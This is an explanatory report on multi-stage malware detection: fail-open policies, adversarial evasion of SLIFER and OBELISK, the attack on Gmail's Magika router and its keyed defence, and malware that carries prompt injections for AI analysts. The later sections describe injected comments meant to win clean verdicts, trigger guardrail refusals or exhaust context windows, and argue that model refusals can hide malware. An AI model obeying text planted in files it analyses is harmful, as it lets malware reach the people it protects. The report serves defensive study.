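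Ponte and colleagues explain this result by saying that most files that cannot be analysed are harmless. Their figures support this only for the pipeline as a whole. The gap between a detector's recall under the two policies equals the share of malware that got no verdict, and the gap between its false positive rates equals the share of harmless files that got none. On the newer dataset, the emulation model alone failed to analyse about 45% of the malware but only 20% of the harmless files. In the full pipeline, 7% of the malware and 20% of the harmless files got no verdict, because earlier stages had already caught most of the malware that emulation could not analyse.

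This calculation also suggests that two of the reported failure rates are wrong. The emulation model fails on about 36% of all files in the newer dataset, so the reported 45% looks like the rate for malware alone. *Quo Vadis* (Trizna, 2022), which introduced this dataset, reported successful emulation for 17,347 of the 27,500 files, a failure rate of 37%. The pipeline's reported 20% likewise matches its rate for harmless files, and its rate for all files is about 12%. These apparent errors don't affect the recall and false positive figures used to choose a policy.

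### When failures are not accidents

SLIFER's failures were concentrated in two kinds of malware, even though nobody had prepared these files to attack it. In the newer dataset, the pipeline reached no verdict on about 29% of keyloggers (programs that record keystrokes) and 16% of droppers (programs that install other malware), but on 2% or less of each of the other five kinds. For an operator who worries mainly about keyloggers, failing open would therefore be much riskier than the average failure rate suggests.

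Some malware also fails in emulation because its authors designed it to be hard to analyse. Trizna attributes most emulation errors to invalid memory operations, but lists anti-analysis techniques among the other common causes. Tampering by malware authors can also leave the measuring software with malformed data, according to *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026).

If an attacker can reliably make the analysis of a malicious file fail, and the other stages raise no alarm, a pipeline that fails open will pass every such file. The case for failing open is that a failed analysis is weak evidence of malware among ordinary files, but that does not hold for files built to cause failures. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos, 2025) showed that outsiders can cause failures in deployed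 tools. Seven of the 18 products tested failed at some stage, and some vendors have since issued patches.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their policy could be harmful in real use. They suggest letting models like MalConv make the final decision on failed files, since these models work on raw bytes and have no measuring step to crash, but they did not test this. MalConv has already examined the file without raising an alarm, so a second look would help only with a lower threshold or a different model. Failed files could also be sent to a person, but people can open only a limited number. A pipeline with a language model needs a similar rule for when the model refuses to answer.

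Whichever rule applies, SLIFER's final label does not show that the analysis failed. A file that four stages examined and cleared gets the same "harmless" label as one that crashed the emulator. The open-source scanner ClamAV can keep some of this information. Its Debian manual page lists an option to look for damaged programs and mark them as broken, and a later stage could then treat those files with more suspicion.

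Microsoft has also moved towards letting files through when a scan fails. Its mail filter once let administrators treat an attachment as malicious if the scan ended in an error or timeout. A company notice reproduced in Handsontek's *Safe Attachments policy* announced the end of that option in June 2023, because errors had become much rarer and the setting could now block harmless messages.

Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, can hold a suspicious file while it checks with a cloud service. By default the hold lasts only 10 seconds, after which the file may run, according to Microsoft's *Configure cloud block timeout period*. The security baseline in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check* (2026) requires a longer hold. This gives the service more time to answer, but the file may still run if no answer arrives before the hold ends.

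An answer can also arrive in time but be too uncertain to act on. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a cloud model that gave a ransomware file an 81.6% probability of being malware. Defender required at least 90% to block a file, so it let the ransomware run.

### A thousand files prepared against one stage

Ponte and colleagues also tested SLIFER against evasion. They took 1,000 malicious files that the decision-tree model detected and altered them with two versions of an automated attack that could query only that model. One version produced 388 files that evaded the model, and the other produced 469. They then ran only those files through the whole pipeline, as a transfer attack on its other stages.

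| Share of altered files detected | 388 files, failures pass | 388 files, failures count as malware | 469 files, failures pass | 469 files, failures count as malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | 86% | 93% | 87% | 95% |
| Without emulation | 76% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 89% | 77% | 94% |
| Emulation model alone | 45% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

These percentages leave out the altered files that failed to evade the decision-tree model. SLIFER would have caught those too, because it contains the same model with the same threshold. So of the original 1,000 files, about 54 evaded the pipeline in one version and 61 in the other, compared with 388 and 469 for the single model. The additional stages helped against an attacker who had not prepared for them. Tuning the thresholds raised the pipeline's detection rate by another two percentage points in both versions.

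At least half of the files that escaped did so because SLIFER lets through files it can't analyse. The attack doesn't seem to have caused those failures, since the emulation model failed on about 35% of the 388 files before they were altered and about 34% afterwards. Before the alteration, an earlier stage caught those files, so it didn't matter that emulation would fail on them.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures contributed more to robustness than emulation did. On the 388 files, removing signatures lowered detection by 15 percentage points and removing emulation lowered it by 10. If failures count as malware, the order reverses, and removing signatures lowers detection by 4 points while removing emulation lowers it by 17. But many of the detections credited to emulation under that policy are files it couldn't run, and the policy would also block many harmless programs.

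The signatures' contribution was partly luck. Twenty files matched no signature originally but matched one after the attack, because the material it added happened to contain patterns included in the rules. Another two of the 469 files stopped matching after the attack. To prevent false alarms, some rules apply only to files with certain general properties, and the attack changed those properties. The attack did not take signatures into account, so these results provide little evidence of how well signatures would work against an attacker who did.

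### Tests of whole pipelines since 2024

In later work from the same group, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) examined that attacker. They first looked more closely at the accidental matches, using pipelines made up of signatures and one static model. They found a rule that matched material in the altered files but had not matched the same material in its original setting, so an attacker who scanned the material beforehand would not have foreseen the match.

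They also found that signatures set a minimum false positive rate, which adjusting the model that runs after them cannot lower, because signatures have no threshold for an operator to raise. The study's 2,700 or so signature rules wrongly flagged just under 1% of harmless files, or about 95 false alarms in the example of 10,000 attachments, before any model had run.

SLIFER's successor, OBELISK, addresses that floor and the slow handling of harmless files (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026). It uses only the 236 signatures that raised no false alarms on the training data, and its static model has two thresholds, so it can clear files as well as block them. In the most aggressive setting, OBELISK clears files that score 0.037 or less, blocks those that score about 0.963 or more, and emulates only the rest. A standard version with a single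 threshold needed at least 4 seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the versions with two. The version quickest to train still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Clearing files early made the pipeline easier to evade, because a malicious file with a low enough score never reaches emulation. Ponte and colleagues tested this with 700 malicious files and four hypothetical attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew only the signatures, one knew only the static model, and one knew both. The standard version was the most robust in almost every case. The version that was fastest to train was among the weakest, partly because its emulation model was trained on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and that model stopped almost none of the files that got past the earlier stages.

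In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when they did. The rules came from public repositories, so the lower figure seems the safer one to assume for an operator who relies on similar collections. These results are probably optimistic, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge, because none of the attacks targeted the emulation stage. The 2026 study also excluded files that a stage couldn't analyse, so it doesn't update SLIFER's comparison of the two failure policies.

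Tests on commercial products suggest that layered detection stops most altered files, but far from all. In *PhantomCall* (2026), files built to evade single research models got past three commercial antivirus engines 14–18% of the time. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading products resisted its altered files, though some were less resilient. Because vendors keep their designs secret, outsiders usually can't tell which stage stopped a file, or whether a file that got through was judged safe or caused a failure.

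## Gmail's file-type router and the malware it misdirected

SLIFER sends every file through the same stages until one of them raises an alarm. Gmail handles far more files of many more kinds, so it routes each one to a scanner built for its type, relying partly on Google's router, Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker could get malware through Gmail by fooling Magika instead of a scanner, and presents a defence that Gmail adopted. Seven of the ten researchers had also worked on Magika, which gave them rare access to a commercial pipeline but also means that people close to the product assessed its defence.

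### Why Gmail routes attachments

An attachment in Gmail goes through signature matching, then one or more routers, and then a specialised scanner. A scanner built for PDFs can look for tricks that only work in PDFs, which makes it better at catching them but too slow to run on every attachment.

The savings in computation are large at Gmail's scale. According to Google, the attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week, and Magika needs 5.77 milliseconds per file on one processor when it handles files in bulk. At that speed, 100 billion files a week would require about 950 processors running constantly. SLIFER's emulation stage took three seconds on a harmless file, and at that speed the same load would require about 500,000 processors.

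Magika also improved detection on ordinary mail. Older tools identify file types with hand-written rules, and adding one space to a file can change the result. In Google's tests, the best of these tools had an average F1 of 88% on the types it supported, compared with 99% for Magika across 113 types. For scripts in Microsoft's PowerShell language, the standard Unix tool scored 1% and Magika 99%. Google estimated that Magika sends several million files a day to Office malware scanners that would otherwise have skipped them. Gmail came to depend on Magika for the file types that the older tools handled badly.

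Magika is fast partly because it reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, however long the file is. A small neural network turns these bytes into a probability for each file type. Each type has its own threshold, because a probability of 0.80 turned out to be reliable for web pages but not for PDFs. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika abstains.

Google published the model's weights in 2024. Its paper on Magika warned that attackers could use them to find small changes to a file that make the model misidentify the file's type, and that making the model resistant would take significant work.

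### What a wrong route costs

A router never calls a file safe, so fooling it may seem less serious than fooling a scanner. But the share of malware that a pipeline catches depends on both. Suppose a router sends a share *q* of malicious PDFs to the wrong scanner. If the right scanner has recall *R* on these files and the wrong one has recall *W*, the pipeline's recall is

(1 − *q*) × *R* + *q* × *W*.

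The table uses invented figures, with *W* at 5% because a scanner for Windows programs would recognise few malicious PDFs.

| Share of malicious PDFs misrouted | Pipeline recall if the PDF scanner catches 95% | Pipeline recall if it catches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 77% | 81% |
| 90% | 14% | 14.5% |

When the router is wrong 90% of the time, even a perfect PDF scanner hardly helps, because it rarely receives the files. The router is also easier to fool than the scanner. The attacker only has to make the file look like another type to a small model that examines 1,536 bytes, rather than hide malicious behaviour from software designed to find it. The table assumes a single router. With several, as in Gmail, a file misses the right scanner only if none of them sends it there.

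Services that send easy queries to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model can have a similar weak point. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) treats the robustness of such a router as a separate problem from the robustness of the models behind it, and reports that attackers could mislead commercial routers too. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three possible results: higher costs, worse answers, and the loss of a stronger model's safeguards when a query goes to a less secure one. If a security team routed alerts this way, an attacker could get a serious alert sent to the weaker model, or waste the team's budget by getting trivial alerts sent to the expensive one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* suggests, as one defence, looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. That could reveal attempts to run up costs, but not attempts to reach the weaker model.

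### Thirteen changed bytes

Nasr and colleagues used 1,130 files from Magika's test set, ten for each of the 113 file types. At the time, Gmail ran the same weights that Google had published, so an attacker could prepare a file using their own copy of Magika and expect Gmail's copy to classify it the same way.

The first experiment altered files without regard to whether they still worked. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify files in 90% of cases, and changing fewer than three was enough for more than half of the files.

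The second experiment required each file to keep its format and function. It covered seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. The attack misled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, which is less than 1% of what Magika reads and usually a far smaller share of the whole file. With no limit on changes, it always succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes.

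The 13-byte result covers only seven formats, which at ten files each would be 70 files. In the paper's abstract, Nasr and colleagues describe making the changes to malware, but the test files were probably harmless. When Google built Magika's dataset, it left out every VirusTotal file that any antivirus engine had flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its contents. A file's type doesn't depend on whether it is malicious, so the result probably carries over to malware. However, Nasr and colleagues confirmed only for the files in their Gmail demonstration that malicious behaviour survived the changes.

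The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. An attacker can change a thousand bytes of an email attachment if the file still works, because nobody inspects them by eye. Keeping changes small matters more for an altered photograph, which has to look unchanged to a person. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### One PDF delivered through Gmail

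Nasr and colleagues tested the whole pipeline with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that signature matching was unlikely to stop it. They altered the file until Magika no longer identified it as a PDF, then emailed it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

Besides Magika, Gmail uses rules based on file extensions. It refuses attachments that end in .exe, and it appears to send anything that ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies it. The demonstration had to get around these rules and an older kind of file-type detection. As a result, the delivered file might not open normally on every recipient's computer, though it did open in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

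This shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. The 90% figure is for Magika, and there is no comparable figure for Gmail. Nasr and colleagues also do not describe a comparison in which they avoided the extension rules but left the rest of the PDF unchanged. Without one, it is hard to be certain that Gmail let the file through because it was misrouted, especially since other antivirus products had missed it too.

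The Gmail team gave permission before the test, and no malware went to anyone else. Gmail then changed its router, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their paper still work against it. They have not released the attack code publicly.

### Defences that more computing power overcame

Gmail's most obvious mistake was to use the same weights that anyone could download. If it used a private model, an outsider would need a transfer attack, which is prepared on substitute models. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make a private model differ from the public one. They assumed that the attacker knew the public design and training code and could collect similar files and train substitutes. They gathered about 20 million files for their own substitutes.

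The easiest option is to train the same design again from a different random starting point, or seed. When the attacker changed ten bytes, files prepared on one substitute model misled the private model 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the actual weights. Adding a second substitute noticeably raised the success rate, and with enough substitutes the attack worked almost as often as one using the actual weights. Models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads many of them will probably mislead one more.

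Giving the private model a different arrangement of layers made a single substitute less useful to the attacker. Using substitutes with a variety of designs restored some of that usefulness, but Nasr and colleagues add that even this cannot guarantee the attacker's success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

Defenders can also hide the private model's preprocessing by having it read its 1,536 bytes from secret positions in the file. At first, this considerably reduced the transfer of attacks from substitute models, but the positions could shift by only a few hundred bytes, so the number of possibilities was limited. An attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from different positions, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also query the private model needed fewer substitutes.

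**Adversarial training.** Nasr and colleagues call adversarial training the most successful defence against adversarial examples, but unlike the options above, it does not leave accuracy on ordinary files largely intact. The defender alters training files as an attacker would and teaches the model to give the correct type for both the original and altered versions. Nasr and colleagues trained models against changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Each model resisted changes within its limit, but attack success rates approached 100% beyond it.

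Accuracy fell quickly as the model was trained against larger changes. Without adversarial training, it identified 99% of ordinary files correctly. Training against 10-byte changes reduced this to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. Errors on both harmless and malicious files tripled in the first case and rose at least tenfold in the second. If the 97% held for Gmail's traffic, the model would misidentify two billion more files for every 100 billion it handled. The real number could differ because the test set had equal numbers of each file type, unlike ordinary mail. An attacker could also apply the same training to their substitutes, which gave Nasr and colleagues another reason not to take this defence further.

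**Similarity unpairing.** Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed this method in 2023. It changes the public model, not the private one. A model's gradient describes how its error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. When two models have similar gradients, the same changes tend to mislead both. The defender therefore continues training the public model to minimise

classification error + *λ* × gradient similarity,

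where *λ* sets how much weight the second term gets. Nasr and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between the two models' gradients. The public model stayed accurate while becoming a worse guide to the private one. Again, the protection weakened when the attacker trained more substitutes in the same way.

### One round of encryption

The defence Gmail adopted also hides how the private model receives its input, but with far more possibilities than a shift of a few hundred bytes. It scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, both in training and in use. The scrambling uses AES, a widely used encryption method that the US standards agency NIST defines in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input becomes 96 blocks. Gmail's router puts each block through one round, while full AES uses 10, 12 or 14, depending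 on the length of the key.

In a round, AES replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows of a four-by-four grid of the 16 bytes, mixes the four bytes in each column, and combines the result with part of the key. It also combines the block with part of the key before the first round, so the same file produces different values under different keys.

Diffusion is the spread of each input byte's influence across the output. Because of the mixing step, changing one byte before a full round changes four of the block's 16 bytes after it. The next round's row shift moves those four bytes into different columns, and its mixing step spreads the change to all 16. CryptoHack's *Diffusion through Permutation*, an exercise on a site that teaches cryptography, also gives two rounds as the point at which every byte affects every other. The official standard omits the mixing step from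 the last round, so a one-round version spreads a change to four bytes only if it keeps that step. Nasr and colleagues call their transformation a modified AES, and it presumably keeps the step.

Suppose an attacker finds a byte that makes a PDF look like an image to a substitute model. The substitute's key turns that change into four new values that the model associates with images, but Gmail's key turns it into four different values, which have no particular link to images in the private model. Changing 13 bytes can alter up to 52 bytes of the scrambled input, and without the key the attacker can't choose their new values. A 128-bit key also has far too many possible values for an attacker to train a substitute for each one, as they nearly could with hidden positions.

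The private model can still learn file types because its key stays the same. Many PDFs begin with the same few characters, such as "%PDF-1.5", which always give the same scrambled values if the rest of the block also matches. When the version number changes from 1.5 to 1.6, only four of the 16 scrambled bytes change after one round, and the model can recognise the other 12. After two rounds, all 16 are different, so the model has to learn the two versions as if they had nothing in common. The same is true of every other small variation within a block.

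This would explain why accuracy fell significantly as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. It also fits their results with another version of AES, which had a large effect on accuracy. That version combines each block with the scrambled block before it, so a difference early in the file affects every later block. Speed was not an obstacle to adding rounds, since one round adds less than a microsecond per file and three add well under a millisecond.

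To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models, trained with different keys and seeds. Changing 50 bytes misled the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those errors may not be due to attacks transferring from the substitutes, since the private model also makes mistakes after many random changes.

The paper's abstract puts this result next to the 90% success rate with 13 bytes, but the two tests seem to have had different rules. The 13-byte test used seven formats and required the files to keep working, while the tests of defences appear to have used all 1,130 files without that requirement. A closer comparison is the first experiment, where five bytes gave 90% success, and this makes the improvement look larger. But the attacker had at most 512 substitutes here, compared with up to 4,096 against hidden preprocessing, and might do better than 20% with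 4,096 keyed substitutes.

### What happened to earlier secret keys

Secret keys have a mixed record in machine-learning security. In the early 2010s, researchers tried them in systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. One, KIDS, used a key in both its learned model and its scores. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who could see KIDS's responses could recover the key with a small number of queries. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports a similar weakness in Anagram, a detector with a secret rule for choosing which parts of the traffic to examine together. An attacker who learned the rule could evade Anagram more easily than if it had used no secret rule.

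Gmail gives an outsider less information. A sender can find out whether a message arrived, but not which file type the router chose, and other filters also affect delivery. Still, Nasr and colleagues concede that an attacker who can make many queries could get past their defence, and their main tests cover only transfer attacks.

Keyed defences for image classifiers came closer to Gmail's design. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes scrambling small blocks of an image with a key before classifying it. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues tested a version that shuffles the pixels in each block. They assumed that the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not the key. The classifier was right on 97% of ordinary images and 0% of the images altered by their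 strongest attack. Their own keyed defence kept 35% accuracy under the same kind of attack.

AES replaces bytes as well as rearranging them, so an attack on shuffled pixels might not work on it. But the result shows that a secret key may offer no protection once the weights are known. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) connects keyed defences with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Gmail's router has not met that standard. Nasr and colleagues tested it against attackers who had neither the key nor the private weights, and they accept that an attacker with full access could still succeed.

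The image studies also suggest that one round of AES may not work as well in other fields. In MaungMaung and colleagues' tests, adding a keyed defence reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80% to about 72%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their approach works because file types are so different, and that it could reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. The scanners' job of telling malicious files from harmless ones may well be such a task.

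### Whether the router is still the weakest link

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make the router harder to attack until it was "no longer the weakest link", and do not claim to have made it secure. That is sensible for a company that has to keep a mail service running, because attackers usually choose the easiest way in, and beyond a certain point a stronger router only sends them elsewhere. Researchers have looked for a complete solution to adversarial examples for more than a decade without finding one. Adversarial training, a partial solution, can significantly reduce accuracy, while one round of AES adds little overhead.

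The study measured only the router, so it cannot establish whether the router has stopped being the weakest part of the pipeline. It does not show how hard it would be to fool Gmail's PDF scanner directly, and the number of changed bytes could not be used to compare the two. A 20% success rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. In the table of invented figures, misrouting 20% of malicious PDFs reduced the pipeline's recall from 94% to 77%, and an attacker who sends many different files may need only one to arrive. However, a real attacker would have to keep the file working and get past Gmail's other rules, so their success rate would probably be lower.

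The defence also depends on how securely Google stores the key and the weights. Someone who stole both could prepare files directly on the private model, as attackers could with the public one before the fix. Nasr and colleagues report that such direct attacks succeed more often than transfer attacks. Using several keys could limit the damage. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) found that an image classifier built from four models with separate keys stayed accurate under attack when one key leaked, while single-key classifiers lost much of their accuracy.

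Replacing a stolen key would take longer than in ordinary encryption, because the private model is trained to recognise file types under one key and would have to be retrained for a new one. Google needed almost seven days to train the original Magika on one machine. More hardware would shorten that, but the company would first have to notice the theft.

Gmail's fix does not protect other organisations that use Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month, and VirusTotal uses the model to help decide which files its language model should analyse. An organisation that routes files with the published weights is in much the same position as Gmail was before the fix. However, Nasr and colleagues tested an older version, so their success rates may not apply to the current one. They released the code for the defence but not Google's training data,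 so anyone who wants a private model with their own key has to collect millions of files first.

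## Malware that carries text aimed at AI analysts

Attackers have begun to put text for AI analysts into their malware, a form of prompt injection. This is possible because a language model can follow instructions written inside a file, unlike Gmail's router, which just sorts files. The text has no effect when the malware runs, and it matters only if a model reads the file before the victim runs it.

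The documented cases go back to January 2025. They differ in the error that the attacker hopes to cause:

| Error sought | Cases | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| False clean verdict | FRUITSHELL, Skynet, part of the Hades campaign | "Harmless" |
| Refusal to analyse the file | Part of the Hades campaign, GuardBreaker | No verdict |
| Exhausted context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | One JavaScript package | A verdict on part of the file, or none |

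### One channel for the question and the file

An AI analyser of this kind first extracts text from the file. A script yields its source code and comments, while a compiled program yields mostly names, messages and other readable fragments. The pipeline adds this text to a prompt in which the operator asks whether the file is dangerous. The model then processes the prompt and this text as one sequence.

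Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, writes in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model cannot reliably tell where the operator's instructions stop and the suspect file starts. Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, so a model may still follow an instruction in the file even when the operator has marked the file's text as untrusted.

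The attacker needs no access to the model or the operator's prompt. The text only has to survive extraction, which comments in a script usually do, though pruning in a tool like VirusTotal's Code Insight might remove it. An attacker's text can also reach a model through logs and support tickets.

### Early attempts at a clean verdict

FRUITSHELL is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. It opens with a two-line comment meant to make a model report the script as harmless. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls it the first malware of its type and cites a report by Google's threat researchers that it was in active use. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, so its author may not have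 been a criminal.

Other people soon copied the comment. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Fetterman found it word for word in nine more scripts from at least four actors, and none of the scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL. The copying shows that the idea appealed to malware authors, but it is poor evidence that the comment worked, because adding it took almost no effort and an author whose script reached a victim would rarely know whether a model had read the comment.

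In another early attempt, a 2025 malware sample known as Skynet also carried text meant to get a clean verdict from an AI model. Check Point Research, which reported the sample, could only speculate that its author was motivated by practical interest, curiosity or the wish to make a personal statement. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's own AI analysis system flagged the file as malicious. The technology news site The Stack reported that the text worked on two general-purpose models, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar, but consistently failed in production systems with even rudimentary checks.

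### The Hades packages

In June 2026, similar text appeared in a large campaign against software developers. The attackers uploaded malicious packages to public collections of open-source code, where developers download components for their own programs. Researchers named overlapping waves of the campaign Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) counts 37 malicious package files in an earlier set and 23 further package versions, all from the main collection for Python.

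Many development teams have a language model check a suspicious package before they install it. Some packages were apparently designed to stop that check before it produced a verdict. Ferreira (2026), in Tom's Hardware, links this trick to the name Hades. The malicious file began with text that resembled material a model is supposed to refuse, followed by the harmful code.

Cohen explains why this can work on a model that is perfectly able to recognise the malware. Many AI services have a guardrail, a separate safety layer that watches what goes into the model and what comes out. When it detects forbidden material, it replaces the model's answer with a refusal. Cohen gave one of the malicious files to several models in the ways that people normally use them:

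| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen | Found the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, before the guardrail deleted the unfinished analysis. Gemini's two results also suggest that the setup mattered more than the model's skill. An automated scanner would normally use the programming interface, so an operator who had tried the file only in Gemini's chatbot would have been misled. The test covered only one file, though, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

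According to the security company ESET, researchers at StepSecurity found that the same campaign also included instructions for any model reading the file to report the malicious package as clean.

ESET also describes a JavaScript package from a separate incident, whose author filled the main file with so much repetitive text that a model might hit its input limit before reaching the malicious script. ESET says the author hoped for this but gives no evidence that it worked.

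### GuardBreaker

ESET itself found an example in an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a group ESET describes as aligned with Russia, had put a comment into a script that downloads further malware. The comment was meant to trigger a model's guardrail, as in the Hades packages, and ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026) reported the discovery in Help Net Security in August, and ESET published a longer account in September.

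The group usually targets transport and energy companies. According to Markovic, it has also given Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence, access to its victims. ESET found that in other recent attacks, UAC-0099's malware checked whether well-known analysis programs were running on the computer. The comment looks like another attempt to avoid analysis, this time by an AI model. It suggests that the group thought a model might read the script, but it doesn't show that the target used one.

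### How a refusal becomes a false negative

A model that refuses to analyze a file gives no verdict, so it hasn't misclassified the file. The refusal becomes a false negative only if the next stage, or the software between the two stages, treats the missing verdict as "nothing found".

Suppose a model would normally catch 90 of 100 malicious packages, but 40 of them carry text that makes it refuse to analyse them. It catches 54 of the other 60. If the next stage lets the refused packages through, recall falls from 90% to 54%. If a person examines them instead and recognises all 40 as malicious, recall is 94%, higher than it would have been without the text.

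BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) concludes about GuardBreaker that an AI analyst's refusal should trigger escalation and never approval. ESET and Cohen agree, and Cohen adds that static analysis or a sandbox could handle the file if no person is available.

The amount of extra work depends on how often the model refuses harmless files. If it refused 1% of 9,900 harmless packages, someone would have to examine 99 of them. That is a far smaller share than in SLIFER, where about 20% of harmless files in the newer dataset ended without a verdict. But guardrails also react to legitimate security work, so a company whose files include attack reports or penetration-testing tools might see a refusal rate well above 1%. The company can measure the rate on its own files before deciding how to handle refusals.

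An exhausted context window can be harder to notice. If the software cuts the file off at the model's limit, the model may return an ordinary verdict on the part it received. "No malicious code found" may then be true of the first half of a file whose second half is malware, and the next stage gets no sign that the reading was incomplete. ESET advises companies to find out exactly what an AI tool inspects. The software that sends the file could report the file's length and how much of it the model received along with the verdict, so that an incomplete reading could be handled like a refusal.

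### How often the text works

Fetterman collected 84 malware samples, dated from January 2025 to July 2026, that carry text aimed at AI analysis. They belong to four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

The 35% figure is for the best techniques, so the average across all of them must be lower. However, Talos's own newsletter, *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), applies it to the techniques in general.

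Each run tests the model's response, and other stages may still stop the file, so the figure also should not be read as a 35% chance of infecting a victim. How well it applies to a particular company depends on the company's model and prompt, and on how similar its incoming malware is to the test files. The number of different files matters too, because 100 runs on one file provide much less information than one run on each of 100 files.

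*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, found that success varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an older model, initially judged 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs to be malicious. Adding crude instructions to the files changed none of those 35 verdicts to harmless, while adding a false but coherent account of the program's purpose changed 30. On Linux programs, the false account changed 16 of 40.

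GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted it better, but they often rated the altered files as less severe or reported less confidence. That can still help an attacker if analysts review the most severe alerts first. A single success rate for "prompt injection" would not show these differences.

### Whether it has fooled a real product

In tests, such text has fooled or blocked several models, including ChatGPT 4o, Sonar, Gemini and Claude. A security tool might use one of these models, but testing the model alone leaves out any other checks in the tool. No named security product is publicly known to have let malware through in a real attack because of such text. According to BugsToday, public reports identify no model or product that the GuardBreaker comment defeated.

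The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. If a scanner records a refusal as "nothing found", its log may not show the refusal, and the company may never learn why the file got through. A vendor that did find out would have little reason to announce it.

*ALIBI* reports that Microsoft's Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of 39 altered programs. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the files' structure, not to the content of the text.

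AI-related malware also seems to be rare on protected computers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked 405 samples and found 12 of them on the company's customers' computers (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). All 12 set off alerts, and the company says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Most of the other samples were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

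This is reassuring about AI-related malware in general, but it is weak evidence about text aimed at AI analysts. Unit 42 counted anything with a connection to AI, including programs that only had "ChatGPT" in the file name. The 12 samples belonged to five families, and Unit 42 mentions no text aimed at AI analysts in any of them. Its endpoint data also ended in June 2025, a year before the Hades packages. Talos's 84 samples therefore can't be compared with Unit 42's 405 to estimate how common the technique is.

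The perfect detection record also calls for some caution. A detector that missed one malicious file in five would still catch all 12 files about 7% of the time. More importantly, Unit 42 searched for files that researchers had already identified, so the list could not include malware that nobody had noticed.

### The argument over safety refusals

Some security professionals blame the companies that make the models. Cisco Talos argued in an August 2026 newsletter that guardrails set by an outside provider can help the attacker, because a refusal can slow or halt an investigation. A person can step in, but the attacker may use the delay to finish. Talos wants security teams to be able to set their own limits, and to lift particular safeguards temporarily when someone with authority approves it. The controls would move into the software that the security team runs around the model.

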